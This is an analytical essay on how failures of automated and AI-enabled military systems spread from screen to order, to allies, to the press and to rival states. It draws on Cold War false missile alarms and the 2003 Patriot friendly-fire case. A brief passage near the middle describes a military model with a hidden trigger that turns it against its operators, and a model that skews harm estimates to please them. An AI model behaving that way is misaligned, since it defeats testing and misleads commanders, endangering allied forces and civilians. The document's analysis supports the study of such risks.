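# How failures of AI-enabled military systems spread through command chains, alliances, the media and rival states

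## How one error spreads beyond the system that made it

Armed forces have relied on automatic equipment to detect aircraft and missiles since the early Cold War, and they now also use software that learns from data. Such software may classify what a radar or camera picks up, sort intelligence reports, rank possible targets or draft courses of action for a commander. Any of it can be wrong about a particular aircraft, building or cargo. A mistake that an operator notices at the console takes a few minutes to correct, but one that nobody notices can lead to an order, then to deaths, and then to a dispute between governments whose leaders never saw the system's original output.

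A *cascade* is the spread of one error's effects to people, organisations or states beyond the system that made it. *Containment* means stopping the error before it causes an action that nobody can undo.

### A radar track and its seven stages

In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a strait. A civilian cargo plane leaves its filed route to avoid a storm, and a coastal air-defence radar picks it up while its identification signal is too weak to read. Classification software compares the plane's speed, height and heading with stored examples and wrongly labels it a strike aircraft, with 71% confidence.

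| Stage | What happens | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The screen shows "hostile, 71%" | A label, where there had been an unexplained track | The weak signal and the odd route, which the label does not show |
| Report | A watch officer writes "probable hostile aircraft inbound" | An officer's rank and name | The 71%, and any mention of software |
| Order | A commander tells a missile battery to fire | Legal authority and a deadline | The other explanations of the track |
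| Action | The missile destroys the plane | A result that nobody can reverse | The last chance of containment |
| Allied message | The government tells its allies that it has shot down an attacker | A government's word, and pressure to show solidarity | The radar data, which stay secret |
| News story | Agencies report the downing of a bomber and cite two governments | A mass audience and apparent confirmation | The word "probable" |
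| Rival's reading | The other state knows that it had no bomber there | A suspicion that the attack was deliberate and the story a cover | The idea of an honest mistake |

Information about uncertainty is lost first. A commander could have acted differently on 71% confidence than on 99%, but the word "probable" covers both. The loss of *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from and how it was produced, causes harm later. By the time news agencies report the story, two governments appear to confirm each other, though the ally knows only what the first government told it, and the first government's only evidence is one radar track. Readers without the full record count two sources when there is only one.

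In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (2026), Dejan Vuletić of the University of Defence in Belgrade describes the same shift inside a single headquarters. A system that fuses intelligence may classify ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. Once the classification appears on a dashboard that several command levels share, he argues, each level reasons from it as a starting point. His article is conceptual and offers no measurements, so it explains how the step from output to report could go wrong but not how often it does.

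The later stages can start without a wrong label, because what a rival state believes about an event can matter as much as what caused it. In March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. India described the launch as an accident and nobody was hurt, but the episode still raised fears of a Pakistani response, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Time to Act* (2023).

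### Decision-support systems and automation bias

A person usually stands between an AI system's output and an order. Much military software consists of *decision-support systems*, which sort information or recommend action while a person formally decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how one might work. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised estimate of harm, which the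 commander and a military lawyer weigh.

A human chooses at every point, but from options the software presents, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this shapes the decision before anyone makes it. They also point to a gap in the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person.

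Militaries are drawn to these systems for their speed and scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence, finding targets and supporting command, to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 2,000 were, in effect, checking one another.

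The main worry about the remaining people is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) lists it among four "complications" of using AI in decisions to go to war. Even diligent operators can develop this bias. If a system is right 95% of the time, an operator who rechecks the evidence for every output will find nothing wrong nineteen times in twenty, and those checks will look like wasted time. Vuletić similarly argues that a good record and a short deadline encourage commanders to confirm that the procedure was correct without examining the substance.

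In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, retells the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. The machine often halted with obscure error messages, and its operators had to press a key to proceed. Because the messages seldom meant anything, operators learned to restart the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day, and they did the same when a real fault occurred. Six patients received overdoses and three died. Dickerson concludes that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure, not a safeguard. One case cannot support so broad a claim, since some approvers do refuse, and experimenters have since tried to measure how often. But the case does show that an approval step can remain in a procedure long after it has stopped catching errors.

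### Counting the errors that get through

A small model makes the importance of checking easier to see:

*expected errors that get through = outputs × error rate × miss rate of check 1 × miss rate of check 2 × miss rate of check 3*

Each check's miss rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it fails to catch, so the rate for a later check covers only the errors that earlier checks missed. An *independent check* uses different evidence from that which produced the claim. In the radar case, that could be a radio call to the pilot, a second sensor, or a telephone call to civilian air traffic control. A senior officer who rereads the watch officer's report is also checking the claim, but not independently, because the report is based on the same evidence.

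Suppose the software produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong, which makes 50 errors. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 20% | 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One such check, then two rereadings that each miss 90% of what reaches them | 50 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 8.1 |
| The same, with software that is wrong half as often | 25 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 4.05 |
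| One check, one rereading, one further independent check | 50 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Three independent checks in a hurry, each missing 50% | 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25 |

The second arrangement lets through about twenty times as many errors as the first, although the two look identical on paper, with three people signing in each. With these numbers, replacing one rereading with a check that uses separate evidence helps more than halving the software's error rate.

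Engineers have long called this common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once after leaving Miami. Having three engines protects an aircraft against the random failure of one, but here mechanics had left the same sealing rings off all three. Spare safeguards can also encourage people to take risks. Managers approved the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger partly because each joint had a second seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

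The model leaves out a lot, most importantly time pressure. It treats miss rates as fixed, but the last row of the table suggests that they rise under a deadline. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania imagines an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, commanders could not practically verify the warning or consult their contingency plans, and human judgement could be reduced to a procedural step. That would push every miss rate in the model towards 100%.

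The expected number of errors that get through also does not reflect severity, since a misidentified lorry and a misidentified airliner each count as one. It does not show whether errors arrive singly or together, either. If one outdated map causes all 50 errors, and each check either spots the bad map or does not, the expected number is still 0.4, but there is a 0.8% chance that all 50 get through at once. A check strict enough to stop every false alarm will also sometimes stop a true one.

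### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Researchers who study industrial accidents took up the problem of time earlier. They usually call it *tight coupling*, which means that the link between steps is so fast or rigid that there is little time to intervene. *Normal Accidents*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes tightly coupled processes as time-dependent because, once started, they must finish within a certain period. A missile battery with four minutes before a suspected bomber arrives is tightly coupled in this sense, whereas a diplomatic protest is not.

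The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He combined tight coupling with interactive complexity, meaning that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot follow in time. In a system with both, small failures will occasionally combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a normal accident because the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be rare.

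On this theory, adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours building systems out of modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Where that is impossible and the potential for catastrophe is great, he would abandon the system.

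The theory also identifies a dilemma for command, because complexity calls for decisions by people close to the event, while tight coupling calls for fast central direction. In the radar case, the battery crew knows the local sky but little about the crisis, and officials in the capital know about the crisis but cannot see the sky. Johnson (2022) applies this dilemma to military AI in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*. (The OODA loop models decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) Johnson infers that confining AI to low-level tactical tasks will do little to confine its effects, because a tactical act can have strategic consequences.

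Perrow's definition of a normal accident is narrower than the popular one, because it covers only accidents in which everybody tried hard to be safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on managers who had not tried. He thought complexity and coupling only made matters worse. By the same definition, if an inquiry finds that a military unit skipped its checks or ignored warnings, the accident was a management failure and cannot be excused as inevitable.

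The best-developed reply comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling raise risk but deny that they make accidents inevitable. Perrow had placed nuclear weapons and military early warning among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, while mining, which he rated lower, is very dangerous. This evidence is less decisive than it looks because, as they concede, a record of near misses with nuclear weapons can show either how well the defences held or how lucky everyone was.

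Their argument about design is more persuasive. Engineers can choose how much coupling to build into a system, whereas Perrow treated it as a property of whole industries. Air traffic control could have been dangerously tightly coupled, but its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

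Leveson and colleagues also separate reliability from safety. An accident can happen when no component fails, and the error-passing model cannot count such accidents. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as designed. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software read the signal as contact with the ground, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and a problem of control. Someone must set constraints on what the system may do, enforce them at every level, and receive feedback on whether they hold. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the situation, and accidents often follow when that model no longer matches the facts.

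In the case of the cargo plane, this means looking beyond the watch officer to a wider group. Did the developers test the software on civilian aircraft that had left their routes? If not, did anyone tell the battery about the gap? Could crews report false labels, and did those reports reach the developers? On reporting, CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer to document the flaws of AI systems and the mistakes of their users, much as the services already record mishaps.

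Better design has limits here. On an aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor may abort a landing, which Leveson and colleagues say works because the sailor can only move the system towards a safe state. An air-defence crew often has no safe option. Holding fire protects an airliner that has been mislabelled as hostile, but if the label is right, it exposes the crew and whatever it defends. Dulac and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian commercial aircraft, as evidence that combat conditions make crews perform worse than they do in peacetime.

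### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Accidental escalation* occurs when an event that nobody in authority intended makes a conflict worse. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when someone makes a conflict worse through a deliberate act without foreseeing its effect on the other side. The escalation in the invented case was inadvertent because the commander gave the order to fire to stop a bomber and did not foresee that the rival would see an attack on its civilians. It would have been accidental if the battery in the strait had been in automatic mode and had fired without an order. An ally who reads the first message and sends fighters to the area as a precaution also escalates inadvertently.

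Preventing a launch that nobody ordered depends largely on locks, tests and firing modes, but preventing a misjudged order also requires sound information and some idea of how the other side will interpret the act. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology itself will. It suggests confidence-building measures, the kind of arrangements Cold War adversaries used to try to avoid wars that neither wanted.

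The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes how technical failures could contribute to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. An attack that uses AI, or that interferes with an enemy's AI, may cause unpredicted failures that spread and escalate the conflict by accident. Inadvertent escalation begins when a system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to its task puts bad information into a decision. CSET also describes deliberate escalation, in which a government discovers that someone has tampered with one of its AI systems, begins to doubt whether its most important forces would work or survive, and chooses to escalate because it believes war is close. This could happen even if the system had produced no wrong output.

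In each route, the technical fault causes harm in combination with strategic pressure and human habits. In the cargo plane example, the crew would probably have waited and radioed the pilot if it had been a quiet year. Even during the crisis in the strait, a watch officer who didn't trust the label might have asked for a second sensor. CSET argues that commanders face a dilemma, because using AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield adds uncertainty about when the AI will fail. It recommends using AI only for narrow questions that suit it and leaving others, such as what an adversary intends, to people. The analysis is based on scenarios, so it shows that these routes are possible but not how likely they are.

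### Whether AI creates new failures

Dickerson considers the failures of military AI familiar ones that now happen faster, though he grants that armed forces have never before put such openly probabilistic systems to high-stakes use. AI is still software within a larger system of people and machines, and engineers have studied for decades how such systems fail. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* focuses on how people work with the technology, and also rejects the belief that the main risks lie in the technology itself.

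In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2020) question whether AI will speed up war at all. They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which decides what matters and how bad a mistake would be. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the need for judgement, and judgement remains slow, human and contested. They expect automation to work well where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and to be risky where goals are clear but data are sparse, with targeting error as their example. Adversaries will also try to change the problem that a system has learned to solve. Wars could become longer and more confused as a result. Experience with Maven counts against part of this argument, since targeting work has become much quicker, but it does not show whether whole wars have become faster.

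By contrast, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI-powered weapons bring new risks, including unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight. Each of these risks has precedents in older systems. The Therac-25 eroded oversight without any machine learning, and the cargo plane could have been shot down because of an ordinary radar, a hurried officer and a fixed rule about speed and heading.

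Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe two failures that are better candidates for being new. A model may behave normally in every test and then act against its operators when a hidden trigger appears, for instance by targeting allied forces. It may also skew its estimates of civilian harm towards what its operators want to hear, as human staffs have long done. The first failure is harder to find in older systems, because it would defeat the testing that Leveson's kind of control depends on. Researchers have observed such behaviour in experiments with advanced AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that it could plausibly affect military systems.

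## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Cold War missile-warning systems used computers that followed fixed rules, not AI, and officers at command posts interpreted the results. Several times the computers reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. The US government has since declassified many officials' memos about the American cases, so researchers can trace an error from a screen in Colorado to a letter from the Kremlin.

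*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes how the American system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two respond to different physical effects, something that causes a false reading in one will not usually cause one in the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command post, to a reserve post in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

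Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls at three levels. The first was a missile display conference among duty officers. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would include the president. False signals were common, because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also pick up other sources of heat. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more about possible threats. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, and no alarm had ever reached the third.

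### Six minutes in November 1979

According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software on 9 November 1979 with a simulated world war that should have run on an off-line backup system. The simulation entered the live system instead, and at about 3 a.m. analysts saw hundreds of Soviet missiles on their screens (UPI, 2019).

In 1979, NORAD's computers automatically sent warnings of a simulated attack to other command centres. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, and they began the alert procedure. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the main official account, contains a memo about the incident from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter.

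Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed signs within sixty seconds that the attack wasn't real, and NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The radars and satellites were working, but the radars detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

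*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters also took off in response to the alert. So did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert and that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

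Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's memo. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, which the memo contradicts. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive document release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown had an interest in showing that his department had coped, and not everyone in the White House found his explanation clear. In a note published in *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of official records, Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called his explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Carter wrote on the memo that somebody should have told him immediately.

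The cause of the 1979 warning is less certain than most retellings suggest. Pentagon briefers told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. The political scientist Scott Sagan treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents, but the refused request suggests that not everyone had tried hard to be safe, as Perrow's narrow definition requires. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO audit for Congress, also blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. A separate test site opened in September 1980.

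### The chip that turned zeros into twos

By then, NORAD had sent out three more false warnings. It constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, in different parts of the message and for different command posts. A count of 000 could become 002 and then 200, so the number of missiles seemed to grow and officers in different places saw different attacks.

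The table draws mainly on the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Reserve post | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles for six seconds | None | Thousands, also briefly | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; six minutes later, 2,020 | 200 after twelve minutes, then 220 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | A single-digit number | 2,020 | None |

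NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route. This helped its officers recognise the error, but also kept them from seeing what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

On 3 June, when the missile count on their screen jumped, duty officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first false display, the command still ordered its crews to their aircraft as a precaution and had them start the engines. At the Pentagon, the screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts disbelieved the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would follow, and the posts were receiving different numbers.

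People also added to the confusion. A NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), records that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat assessment conference had already started the launch process. It stayed in the air for several hours.

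Engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June it recurred, a program written to catch it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and reformatted the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter in July that nobody could make the chip fail again.

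The best-known story about these alarms may describe the one in June 1980 rather than the one in November 1979. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the June fault because it contains only twos and zeros, but the figure of 250 does not fit. The Arms Control Association also attributes the June alarm to the simulation software from November, so the retellings have merged the two nights at some point.

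### Brezhnev's letter and the American answer

The alarm of November 1979 ended within minutes, but the dispute about it lasted nearly six weeks. American newspapers had reported the alarm by 11 November. Sources told the New York Times that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. They may have meant this to reassure, but it alarmed Moscow.

On 13 November, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The date comes from a memo that the secretary of state wrote that day (Vance, 1979), though some later records give 14 November. Brezhnev did not dispute that the alarm was an error, but he asked what kind of system could allow it and wrote that such mistakes must be impossible, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown, and wrote that the world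 could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without the president's knowledge.

Brezhnev therefore treated the false alarm as evidence that American leaders had weak control over their nuclear forces, not as preparation for an attack. He cited only reports of the incident, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert independently.

US officials disagreed about what Brezhnev's message meant. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, called it the start of a propaganda campaign and pointed out that the Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same position. NATO ministers were due to decide in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Odom feared that the Soviets would use the incident to turn the public against the plan, and he wanted a sharp reply.

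Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, at first opposed any reply, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin of Odom's memo. In his own memo, published by the State Department (1979), Shulman asked whether Americans wouldn't worry if a similar Soviet alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

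The officials who wanted a sharper reply prevailed, partly by accident. The Pentagon drafted a stern text, and Vance, who approved a version of it by mistake, did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December, a State Department official handed the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted US forces were under reliable control. Yet Carter agreed with one of Brezhnev's main complaints. He too thought he should have been told of the false alarm immediately. Later that month, the Soviets answered that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start an argument.

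Among US allies, the Dutch defence ministry urgently asked for facts because it expected a question in parliament, and Danish members of parliament also asked about the alarm. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram about the planned missiles, told US diplomats to brief NATO governments before the Soviets could exploit the story. According to Sagan, the briefing introduced a new error by attributing the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that never happened. But the briefing's wording is ambiguous and may refer only to the minutes before the all-clear.

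The documents do not show whether Brezhnev was frightened, saw a chance to embarrass Washington, or both, though he wrote privately before TASS took up the theme. After the June alarms, Dobrynin raised the subject again, and journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and ready their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, but said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

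### What Petrov reported in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, received several launch warnings. Instead of reporting an attack, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. UPI attributes the warnings to sunlight on high clouds, which the system probably mistook for the glare of rocket motors.

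Petrov could not have been certain that the warning was false. But the system was new, and a handful of missiles would have been an unlikely way to start a nuclear war, because it would have left most Soviet forces able to strike back. Petrov gave similar reasons in interviews years later. They are plausible, but memories shaped by fame are weaker evidence than a log from that night would be.

Petrov judged a missile warning and reported on it to his superiors. For a war to start, they would have had to believe the warning and order a strike, and any of them could have asked what the radars showed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* nevertheless concludes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, and popular accounts go further and credit him alone with preventing one.

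Soviet leaders might not have been calm enough to question a false warning of a missile attack. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear attack the agency's main task from 1981. By the autumn of 1983, when Andropov led the country, senior Soviet officials feared to varying degrees that NATO would use an exercise as cover for a first strike. Petrov kept a false report from reaching these officials, but nobody can say how likely they were to act on it.

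### Why the alarms went no further

Independent sensors did most to contain the American errors. The satellites and the newest radar watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, so a fault in NORAD's computers could not alter it. The radars that watched for land-based missiles lacked this protection because they reported only through NORAD. In 1983, Petrov had to rely more than the Americans had on his sense of what a real attack would look like.

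A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take much less. Gates estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so the six minutes that officers needed in November 1979 could have used up nearly all of that time. The nuclear strategist Bruce Blair argued that the time available had been shrinking since the late 1970s, when US war plans began to include an option to launch while an attack was still on its way.

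Sagan doubts that the safeguards would have worked as well under worse conditions. He argues that officers would have been more nervous in a crisis, and that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made a false warning look real. In March 1980, between the two sets of alarms, the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the unusual flight of one prompted a threat assessment conference. If the faulty chip had malfunctioned that day, the false warning would have coincided with real missiles on the sensors.

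The last safeguard was that officers were free to disbelieve the computer. Hart and Goldwater wanted to protect this freedom by keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. Long experience of false signals also made disbelief easier, but it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. The senators asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

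### AI in the systems that feed nuclear decisions

Most governments that have discussed AI and nuclear weapons have concentrated on the decision to launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, considers this the easier part of the problem. As of September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it almost certain that AI would enter the systems around them. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks also shape what leaders believe in a crisis.

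He worries that an error in one model could spread through connected systems without decision-makers knowing that AI had shaped their information. For example, a language model might summarise reports for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons, and an analyst might later use the summary in a nuclear assessment without saying where it came from.

Officers disbelieved the alarms of 1980 because the sensor data did not match the computer's output, the numbers made no sense and the command posts saw different things. AI could hide such inconsistencies. Suppose that one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, and another turned the results into a single summary for every command post. If the first model made a mistake, the sensors would seem to agree and every command post would receive the same plausible summary. Several checks might still exist on paper, but they would all rely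 on the same flawed input, which is the common-mode failure described in the error-passing model.

Training data could create the same dependence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train launch-detection models partly on simulations, because there are no records of large nuclear attacks. Two detectors trained on the same simulations could fail on the same unfamiliar event, even if one detected heat and the other used radar.

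The same article also sets out the case that such fears are exaggerated, since many of them depend on armed forces acting against their own interests. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to automate early warning fully, and militaries test critical systems rigorously because they want them to work. In 2022, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. According to the article, states that are confident of surviving a first strike are likely to take fewer risks with AI. The Soviet Union lacked that confidence when it developed Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond after an attack.

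Shanahan accepts that AI could also improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently. Software that correctly dismissed most of the signals behind those 1,544 routine conferences would give officers more time for the few that mattered, but less practice at doubting what they saw.

The defenders have a strong answer to the fear of a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a weaker one to Shanahan's concern. Keeping a human involved does not help much if everything that person reads depends on the same model. Shanahan therefore wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. If the disclosure named the model, an officer could see that two apparently separate reports relied on the same model, but would still need other evidence to tell whether the model was wrong.

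## Patriot batteries and allied aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq. The crew had one radar, a computer's label for the aircraft and about a minute to decide, whereas the officers who disbelieved the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could check separate sensors and telephone other headquarters. Patriot batteries had a part in two more cases of friendly fire over the next ten days or so. None of these cases involved AI, because the Patriot's software applied fixed criteria that engineers had programmed.

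### How a Patriot battery classified a track

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

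The computer sorted tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British inquiry. In IFF, a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal to another aircraft, whose equipment replies automatically. IFF has five modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

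A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile. A missile does not reply because it carries no IFF equipment, but a friendly aircraft may also fail to reply because its equipment has broken or the battery is using the wrong code.

Upgrades had also let the software engage targets automatically. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that this auto-fire mode left crews even less time to intervene. More generally, the Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Relying so much on automation would have made more sense under a heavy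 missile attack.

The imbalance affects how far anyone should trust a hostile label:

*share of hostile labels that are false = false labels ÷ (false labels + correctly labelled missiles)*

Suppose the software labels one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile and recognises every real missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about two false labels alongside nine true ones, so almost a fifth of its hostile labels would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, about one hostile label in 440 would have been false at the same error rate. A crew trained for a war with 900 missiles would have good reason to trust the screen, but that training would prepare them badly for a war with nine.

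The invented error rate gives a result close to what happened. The Board counted eleven Patriot targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, but he appears to include a case in which the aircraft fired at the Patriot. The true rate of false labels was probably higher than one in 20,000, because the calculation leaves out false labels that crews did not fire on.

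### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight profile met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

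The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The system sent an IFF signal and received no reply. The crew fired, believing it was acting in self-defence, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

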